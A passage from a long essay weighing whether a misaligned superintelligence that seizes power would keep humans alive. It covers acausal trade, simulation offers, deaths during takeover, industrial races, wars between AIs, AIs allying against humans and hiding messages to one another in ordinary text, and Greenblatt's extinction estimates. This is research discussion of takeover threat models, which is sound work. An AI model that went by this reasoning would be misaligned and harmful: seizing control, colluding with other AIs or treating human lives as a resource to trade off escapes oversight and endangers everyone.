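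Today's AI companies couldn't carry out the plan themselves. In *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?*, from their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would easily notice when it had left an artificial test environment. They grant that it might worry a little about being in a larger simulation run by more advanced beings, but say this worry would have little to do with what its makers did. Matolcsi agrees that present technology wouldn't fool an AI. He published his essay partly so that a future AI could learn from it that some humans wanted to make such offers. *Message to Any Future AI*, which builds on Nelson's idea, tells the AI that it is probably in a test of its benevolence with an unknown number of levels, so escaping one simulation might only lead to another.

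### Whether the successful worlds could and would pay

Soares's other objections apply to both simulations and acausal trade. He doubts that there would be enough successful branches to offer enough in return. If someone thinks humanity has a 20 per cent chance of surviving, it doesn't follow that humanity survives in 20 per cent of the branches. An engineer might be unsure whether a bridge will hold, although it will in fact hold in nearly every branch or in almost none. If 75 independent quantum coin tosses all had to go our way, the successful branches would have about 1/(4 × 10²²) of the weight of the failed ones, and all their resources together wouldn't be enough to trade for a single star for us.

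The table shows the smallest fraction of their resources that successful branches would have to offer, assuming perfect predictions and using the earlier estimates of what a superintelligence loses by sparing us.

| Failed branches for each successful one, by weight | To keep uploads | To buy a month's delay | To preserve Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 65 billion | 1 in a billion |
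| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 65 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 billion | 1 in 100 | 15 in 100 | more than they have |
| 4 × 10²² | more than they have | more than they have | more than they have |

Matolcsi and Greenblatt thought Soares's figure was much too pessimistic. Soares presumably thinks his work on AI risk makes a catastrophe at least slightly less likely, perhaps by one part in ten billion. A few tiny quantum fluctuations could have prevented his birth, and so changed humanity's chances by about that much, which is far more than Soares's 75 coin tosses allow. This is a good argument against his most extreme number, but the table shows that one success for every ten billion failures still wouldn't be enough to preserve Earth.

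Soares agreed that 75 coin tosses would very likely be enough to save humanity if they happened 50 years earlier, because they could change who was born. He had meant the figure for people who could already hear the factories coming. But the further back the branches split, the less the survivors have in common with us, and the more failed worlds they would have to consider. Matolcsi doesn't mind going back 200 years, since he needs only civilisations similar enough to ours to have the same idea.

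Soares also wondered how the survivors would know what to pay with, since an AI in one failed branch might want paperclips and another might want gold obelisks. Matolcsi answered that the survivors could pick AIs at random from those that humans could plausibly have built. If one failed branch in a million produces an obelisk-maker, about one payment in a million goes towards obelisks, so an obelisk-maker can expect its fair share. He offered Soares a judged bet on this part of the argument. While they worked out the terms, Soares conceded that the survivors didn't need to identify exactly which AI had killed us.

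Even if successful civilisations had the resources, they might prefer to use them on something else, because they can't fill a planet with things they value if they give it to a paperclip-maker. Soares guessed that one large universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones, so the trade wouldn't be worthwhile even if nothing were lost in making it. Matolcsi found this hard to reconcile with warnings that everyone's children are going to die. He argued that if their deaths matter so much, one part in a hundred million of the future is a small sacrifice to prevent them.

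Someone who had survived might feel differently, though. Matolcsi worried that after a million comfortable years he would no longer want to give up ten planets for people in another branch. One reader compared his promise to that of a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Others said the survivors could simulate the people who had died and give them good lives at home, without giving their killers anything. That would take fewer resources, but Matolcsi wants to prevent people on Earth from being killed, and simulating them afterward wouldn't do that.

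### Insurance between worlds

Civilisations that don't yet know their own fate have a more selfish reason to promise help. Greenblatt imagines three inhabited planets, each with an even chance of losing control to AI. The inhabitants of each would give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying, so they agree that any planet that succeeds will give the AIs on the others resources in return for sparing their makers. If their chances are independent, everyone is safe unless all three planets fail, so each planet's risk of death falls from 50 per cent to 12.5 per cent. If only one planet succeeded and had to save both of the others, it would still give up only about two billionths of its resources.

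This insurance is no use if alignment is easy enough for all three planets or too hard for all three. Soares expects failures to be strongly correlated. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a tumour the size of a grapefruit who asks to join an insurance pool against cancer. Greenblatt replied that we should imagine joining at the age of ten, before anyone had started smoking. Soares thought a competent civilisation would look into its own prospects first and would distrust any contract that became void if it read the terms closely.

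Greenblatt thinks that even if alignment is very hard, more than one in a thousand civilisations that seemed as competent as ours would succeed. Each successful civilisation would then have to protect about a thousand failed ones, which would take a millionth of its resources if it preserved a whole planet for each. Soares worked through a less favourable case in which successful civilisations contribute a millionth of their resources, only one civilisation in a thousand succeeds, and the AIs demand a thousand times as much because they can't see their trading partners. Each failed civilisation would then get about a trillionth of a successful one's resources. By Greenblatt's estimates, that is enough to preserve people as uploads but not to preserve Earth.

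Once a civilisation has won, it gains nothing by giving up planets to protect those that failed. A winner that followed causal decision theory would therefore keep its planets unless it was kind, while one that followed functional decision theory would give some up, because it would choose the policy that would have been best before it knew the result. Soares thinks kindness is the more likely motive, and it would make the winners' side of the deal less controversial. For the deal to work, the indifferent superintelligence on the failed planet would still have to reason acausally, believe it might be in a simulation, or expect to meet the winners.

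Matolcsi also accepts that these arguments might not protect people during the takeover itself. An AI in a hurry to defeat its rivals would give up a few planets to win sooner, so it might use weapons of mass destruction if they helped. He agrees with Christiano, who put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at about 50 per cent.

### Sparing humans as a signal

An indifferent superintelligence might also spare humans to protect its reputation, even if it doesn't expect anyone to offer it anything in return. If it expects to meet other powerful beings one day, it has reason to show that it can live alongside weaker ones. Living humans would be evidence of this, and it could offer that evidence without letting anyone inspect its mind. Killing them would also be irreversible, and some of the beings it meets might have been built by species that punish AIs for destroying their makers.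 Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan* reports that Bostrom has a related concern and wants any superintelligence we build to get along with those that aliens may have built.

This argument doesn't need functional decision theory, because the strangers would see the humans and react to them. A superintelligence that also reasons acausally might have another reason to spare its makers. If it expects similar minds elsewhere to make the same choice, its restraint would be correlated with restraint in the other superintelligences it might meet.

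It isn't clear what the strangers would learn from a superintelligence's decision to spare humans, however. Sparing them would use perhaps a billionth of its resources, so a superintelligence that planned to betray the strangers could do it as easily as one that planned to keep its promises. If sparing one's makers were common enough, a superintelligence that arrived without them might still look dangerous. But the strangers might consider humans too unimportant to ask about.

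From millions of light years away, the strangers also couldn't easily distinguish a free civilisation from one whose members had electrodes in their heads to keep them smiling. The superintelligence could kill everyone and later show visitors a convincing copy, which might delay its expansion less than keeping the originals alive. It could invite inspectors or leave durable records, but nobody would arrive or read them until long after the dangerous first months. If the strangers expected such evidence to be fake, they would ignore it, and a superintelligence that foresaw this would have no reputation to gain by keeping anyone alive.

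## How a caring superintelligence could still fail

Most people could still die even if a superintelligence cared about them without any of the distortions described earlier. Christiano gives a 50 per cent chance to an AI takeover killing billions, and he doesn't think plain indifference accounts for most of that risk. His figure also covers fighting during the takeover, AI systems that care a little but fail to coordinate, and systems that want people dead.

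### Deaths during the takeover

The argument that sparing humanity takes few resources applies to an AI that already has power. During a takeover, the AI is risking everything it hopes to own. Suppose that killing most people would raise its chance of success by Δ, and that it would give up a fraction w of everything to keep them alive. It spares them only if

$$w>\Delta .$$

An AI that would give up a billionth of everything to save humanity would still kill us all if that raised its chance of taking over by slightly more than one in a billion. If killing us raised that chance from 99 per cent to 99.1 per cent, the AI would have to care a million times as much to hold back. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt likewise thinks that very slight concern for humans would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover, though strong concern could prevent them.

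How much an AI gains by killing people depends on how far ahead of them it is. Christiano wrote in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that a very powerful system would gain almost nothing, because it could keep the chance of serious human interference below one in a billion with less than a trillionth of its resources. But an AI only a little more capable than humanity as a whole would face the risk of missiles, sabotage and people building a rival AI. One reader of the Redwood Research notes thinks such an AI would release an engineered virus as soon as robots could keep its machines running, because that would make the rest of its plan much simpler.

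Greenblatt is less sure, partly because human coups usually kill a small share of the population. Readers objected that coup leaders need people to rule, whereas an AI would not. He answered that rulers who live off minerals need very few citizens, but another reader pointed out that even those rulers have to fear sanctions. His argument about timing seems better. Mass killing provokes a response and makes the outcome less predictable, while an AI that people still tolerate can build power quietly and keep some human allies. In AI 2027, killing everyone at the end barely affects whether the takeover succeeds. Greenblatt also asks whether killing 90 per cent of people would help an AI much more than killing 30 per cent.

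A quiet takeover takes time, though, and an AI with rivals may not have enough. Another reader pointed out that if there are several misaligned AIs, each has a reason to strike first, even with a risky plan. The reader's example was provoking a nuclear war, which would hurt people more than machines if enough robots, power stations and factories survived to rebuild. Greenblatt thinks such a war would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity, and the reader accepted that his own fears about nuclear winter were out of date.

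The same pressure would affect a caring superintelligence that was one of several on Earth. Suppose a plan that kills nobody takes a month longer than one that kills billions, and a rival has a 5 per cent chance of taking over during that month. The caring superintelligence would choose the slower plan only if it valued those lives at more than 5 per cent of everything it could win. Failed takeovers could also kill many people. Greenblatt notes that having many rogue AIs in different situations makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from something like a pandemic.

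### Too late, too weak or too busy

A caring superintelligence might harm nobody but still fail to protect humanity because others divided Earth before it arrived. Suppose ten systems reach superintelligence at different times, only one cares about humans, and only the first three gain lasting power. If caring doesn't affect speed, the caring system has a 30 per cent chance of being among those three. Its chance would be lower if avoiding harm to people slowed it down.

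Even if every superintelligence on Earth cared slightly about humans, an industrial race could still kill everyone. If ten of equal size were each doubling their industry every month, one that paused alone for a month would lose almost half its share, and the others would still overheat the planet. All ten would prefer to pause together, but none would pause without trusting the others to do the same, so having more systems that care wouldn't help unless they could also make an agreement.

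A superintelligence in a race might try to protect people without pausing for long. Greenblatt suggests that an AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, and slow down only while it moved people into them. Suppose that ten equal AI systems start with as much industry between them as humans have today, and that sheltering everyone would take ten years of today's industrial output. If their industry doubled every month, after a year each system would have about 410 times today's industry and could shelter everyone in nine days. If one system spent those nine days on shelters while the others kept growing, its share would fall from 10 per cent to 8.3 per cent, which is far more than an AI that cared only slightly about people would give up. By then the ten systems would be releasing a quarter as much heat as the Sun supplies to Earth, eventually enough to warm the planet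 by about 16 °C. If the caring superintelligence waited longer, the shelters would take a smaller part of its output, but fewer people might live to reach them.

A sole superintelligence would have no competitors, but it might still never get around to protecting humans. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, even when doing so would take very little. If a company with sales of $100 billion a year gave a billionth of them to some cause, it would give $100, which is too little to get management's attention. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that a superintelligence would neglect humans in this way, since a mind running an enormous industrial expansion may handle small aims better than a company does. A billionth of the reachable universe is also about 20 galaxies, which seems large enough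 to deserve some thought. But the superintelligence would have to consider humans early, because protecting them would constrain where it built its factories and how much heat they released.

Humans could also be one small concern among many. One of Greenblatt's readers imagines an AI that would give us a tiny fraction of its resources but cares just as much about vast numbers of other things. If it gave a billionth of its resources to each of a hundred million such concerns, it would give up a tenth of everything it had, and it would have a good reason to drop some of them. Another reader pointed out that an AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as about people would lose more by protecting them all. That seems right, but the loss is limited, because leaving Earth intact would protect most of the animals along with the people. Greenblatt thinks doing so would probably use less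 than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources.

A superintelligence might also behave irrationally. Levin notes in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that when current AI systems defy people, they have usually hallucinated or slipped into a malicious persona rather than calculated what they would gain. He imagines a future system whose physics experiment upsets its whole picture of the world, and which then tries to kill everyone at great risk to itself. Today's failures are fairly weak evidence about a system competent enough to take over the world. But nobody could stop a sole superintelligence, so a single episode like this could be enough to kill everyone.

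### One hostile system

Greenblatt thinks it is unlikely but possible that a superintelligence would want humans dead, or want to alter them in ways they would consider as bad as death. Humans appear throughout the training data, so an AI could develop a preference about what happens to them. But he expects that most AIs, on reflection, would want something less specific than a particular fate for the people now alive. An AI that makes threats could also have a reason to harm people, even if it felt no hostility toward them.

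The arithmetic that makes a caring superintelligence more likely as the number of systems grows also makes a hostile one more likely. If each of ten systems has an independent 1 per cent chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one is hostile is

$$1-0.99^{10}\approx 9.6\% .$$

Suppose each system has a 10 per cent chance of caring, a 1 per cent chance of being hostile, and is otherwise indifferent. Suppose also that one caring system can protect people from any number of indifferent ones, but that one hostile system can kill everyone whatever the others do. Humans then survive if at least one system cares and none is hostile. With n systems, the chance of that is 0.99ⁿ − 0.89ⁿ.

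| Number of systems | At least one cares | At least one is hostile | Humans survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 39% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 59% |
| 23 | 91% | 21% | 73% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% | 60% |
| 100 | almost certain | 63% | 37% |

On these numbers, people would be safest with 23 superintelligences, and each additional one would increase the danger. If the systems tended to turn out alike, adding more would change the risk less.

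The last column assumes that attack is easier than defence. That could well be true of engineered diseases, because a defender has to protect billions of vulnerable people. Even if it has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each attack, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one in a hundred gets through. The caring superintelligence might do better by moving people into sealed shelters, inspecting its rivals' laboratories or threatening to retaliate. The threat would probably deter a system with only a weak preference for eliminating humans, since it would lose much more than it gained, but a system that wanted people dead above everything else would attack anyway.

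### Why superintelligences might fight when a deal would suit both

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would usually prefer some division of it to fighting. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this standard model of war to a conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human power. He says the model stops being interesting when one side is dramatically stronger, as when a person steps on an anthill. It therefore fits a conflict between two well-matched superintelligences better than one between a superintelligence and humanity.

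Let p be the chance that side A wins everything, and let d be the fraction of the resources that the war destroys. If they fight, A expects p(1 − d) of the resources and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). If they are evenly matched and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each expects 40 per cent. Any division that gives each of them more than that is better for both than war.

They may fail to find one if they disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chance of winning at p_A, while B puts A's chance at p_B, both can prefer a deal only if

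$$p_A-p_B\ \le\ \frac{d}{1-d}.$$

If the war would destroy a fifth of everything, a deal is still possible when A rates its own chances of winning up to 25 percentage points higher than B rates them. But in a year's war on Earth that did no lasting damage, the winner would lose only about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, so the two superintelligences would have to agree on the odds to within that fraction. The vastness of space, which makes humanity easy to spare, also gives superintelligences less reason to avoid a war. They would have more reason to avoid one if each preferred a guaranteed half of the universe to an even chance of all of it, or if the war might cripple them both.

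Goldstein gives several reasons to expect humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody has fought such a war, AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems behave unpredictably in new situations, and each side has a reason to bluff. Two superintelligences would understand each other better than humans understand AI, but a war between them would be just as unprecedented.

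Even if the two sides agree about the odds, they may not be able to rely on each other's promises. Here Goldstein worries mainly about a shift in power. If one side will soon be much stronger, it can accept a deal now and demand a better one later, so the other side may prefer to fight while it still can. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for this sort of reason.

Suppose a caring superintelligence and an indifferent one are equally strong today, but the indifferent one is improving itself so quickly that next year it would win a war nine times out of ten. Again, war destroys a fifth of everything. The caring superintelligence can expect 40 per cent if it attacks now. If it accepts an equal split, the indifferent one can reopen the deal next year, when it could expect 72 per cent from a war and would settle for no less. That would leave the caring superintelligence with 28 per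 cent at most, so it attacks now, although both would have preferred a lasting equal split. Sudden jumps in ability are especially dangerous because they leave less time to adjust the terms.

Some concessions are also hard to bargain over because they themselves change the balance of power. Goldstein gives the example of the Golan Heights, where holding the high ground gave a military advantage. He suggests that AI systems could find the right to improve themselves just as hard to bargain over, since even a limited right would let one side become somewhat stronger. A caring superintelligence that asked its rivals to slow their factories for the sake of humans would face the same difficulty, because they would suspect it of trying to get ahead.

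Once a war started, human survival would depend on whether the two sides limited it. Goldstein draws on Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy and argued that enemies can limit a war by stopping at obvious lines, such as a coastline, the difference between soldiers and civilians, or the first use of nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

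Such limits are easier to keep when both sides have similar things to lose. Goldstein fears that AI systems would have no civilians or cities comparable to ours, and that the computers an enemy wanted to destroy might be in human cities. Two superintelligences might agree to spare each other's chip factories, since both would have them. But only one would regard humans as civilians, so the other would get nothing comparable in return for sparing cities. Power stations would also be obvious targets, and people depend on them for water, food and hospitals.

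### Alliances that leave humans out

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues against trying to stay safe by playing AI systems off against each other, as some people hope to do. According to the paper, this would fail even if the AIs had no loyalty to each other, because they could negotiate with each other much faster and in far more detail than with us.

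The essay compares humanity to a tribe whose land two hostile industrial nations want to colonise. The tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in exchange for protection. That nation seriously considers the offer, but it meets its enemy many times before it next meets the tribe. At those meetings, it hints at the offer to win small concessions on other matters. The enemy works out what the tribe is planning and makes a better offer, and the two nations divide the land. Superintelligences could go further by building a joint successor or hiding messages to each other in ordinary text. None of them would gain by inviting humans to join, since they would have to share the resources with one more party.

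A reader replied that real colonial powers fought each other constantly, often with local allies on both sides. The Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and he thinks their choice of allies probably mattered. But he didn't claim that colonised peoples generally ended up better off. He also expects AI systems that partly share human values to form a coalition, with humanity as their natural common cause, and the remaining AIs to unite against that coalition.

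The argument is weaker if one of several superintelligences on Earth cares about humans, because that one could attend every meeting and negotiate as fast as the rest. But it might trade away some of our interests for things it wanted more, much as the colonial power used the tribe's offer. The others might also prefer to exclude it. If ten equal systems were dividing the future, excluding one would raise each remaining share from a tenth to a ninth. That gain is large compared with the loss from a short war, though each of the nine might worry about being excluded next.

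Goldstein suggests building AI systems with very different designs, so that they would find it harder to act together against us. He cites Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who is safe from a mob of twenty as long as the mob can't coordinate. Different designs could help people prevent a takeover. But if one happened anyway, the same differences would make it harder for a caring superintelligence to get the others to stop overheating the planet.

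### Greenblatt's estimate and its critics

In September 2025, Greenblatt estimated the odds in notes for Redwood Research that he describes as low-effort and very speculative. Assuming an AI takeover, he puts the chance that the AIs are at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive at perhaps 85 per cent. He thinks that such a motivation would be insufficient about 20 per cent of the time, because of impatience, an uncoordinated race, or neglect. Together, his estimates give about a 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68) that a slight motivation exists and is enough.

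He then makes two small adjustments. He thinks there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AIs care much more than slightly, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on humans, which would overcome most of the obstacles. Some AIs might also not want rapid industrial expansion. His estimates for each cause of death follow.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
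| Active motives to kill or alter people | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

Together, these give about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so overall he expects an AI takeover to kill about half of everyone alive. In a later comment, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from 25 to about 35 per cent, and the chance that it causes something effectively like extinction from 15 to about 25 per cent. He said uncertainty about what counts as extinction explained much of the change.

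The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance that AIs have at least a slight motivation to keep us alive. One reader liked the reasoning but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. With that figure, the chance that AIs have such a motivation and that it is enough falls from about 70 per cent to about 10 per cent. Since Greenblatt expects everyone to die if the AIs have no such motivation, the reader's figure would imply that at least 85 per cent of takeovers end in extinction.

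This reader puts the chance that the AI cares because of its training at only 1 per cent. The reader thinks so much would have to go right for an AI to still care about people once it is superintelligent that developers who managed it would probably have prevented the takeover too. That is a good reason to expect fewer strongly caring AIs among those that take over, but it applies less to AIs that care only slightly. An AI that would give up only a billionth of its resources for humans has almost as much reason to seize power as an indifferent one, so a takeover is little evidence of whether an AI cares slightly or not at all.

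Greenblatt's 85 per cent isn't the chance that the AI itself cares, either. He attributes about 60 per cent of the hope to trade, including deals with aliens and acausal trade, and only 40 per cent to the AI's own concern. His estimates that an AI would care enough by itself range from a little over 50 per cent to 35 per cent. In the comment with the lower figure, he put the chance that trade would give it a sufficient reason at 75 per cent, provided that the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody pays more for some other outcome. If those conditions always held and the two reasons were independent, the chance of at least one would be

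$$1-0.65\times0.25\approx 84\% .$$

If the conditions held only half the time, the figure would be 59 per cent. Greenblatt accepts that the reasons aren't fully independent, because both would be less likely if humans wouldn't bother to rescue other humans. Another reader puts kindness at most at about 25 per cent, and would put rescue through trade below 1 per cent if he didn't doubt his own reasoning.

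Levin estimates that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people. He thinks it would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone, because people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back desperately and either win or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids also keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

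Levin finds it hard to believe that an AI would care enough to take over without killing people but too little to avoid killing billions as a side effect. But an AI that cared slightly could easily spare people during the takeover if bloodless methods worked well enough, then let them die later if saving them from the factories meant losing an industrial race. His point about resistance is stronger, because a fight that began during the industrial expansion could give an AI a reason to kill people even if it had no wish to before.

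His 89 per cent also seems to depend on what he counts as a takeover. Over all futures, including those without one, he gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a few people in something like a zoo. He gives 8 per cent to its killing between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and 63 per cent to its killing fewer than 1 per cent. If the middle group loses half its people on average, then

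$$\frac{29+4}{29+8}\approx 89\% ,$$

which matches his figure only if none of the futures with few deaths involves a takeover. If 10 of those 63 percentage points were nearly bloodless takeovers, expected deaths would fall to about 70 per cent.

Deaths could also come much later than these estimates suggest. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* considers a gradual transition in which superintelligences are moderately likely to be somewhat nice, but nobody has fully solved alignment or built extremely robust safeguards. Its author still expects most biological humans to die or die out 10 to 80 years later. Some might be uploaded without clearly having agreed to it, and others might have to give up their humanity much faster than they would like.

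Greenblatt doesn't think people should act much differently now depending on whether an AI takeover would kill 25 per cent of them or 90 per cent. Even if everyone survived, humans would have lost control of the future, and he expects the AIs would probably make much worse use of it than humans would.
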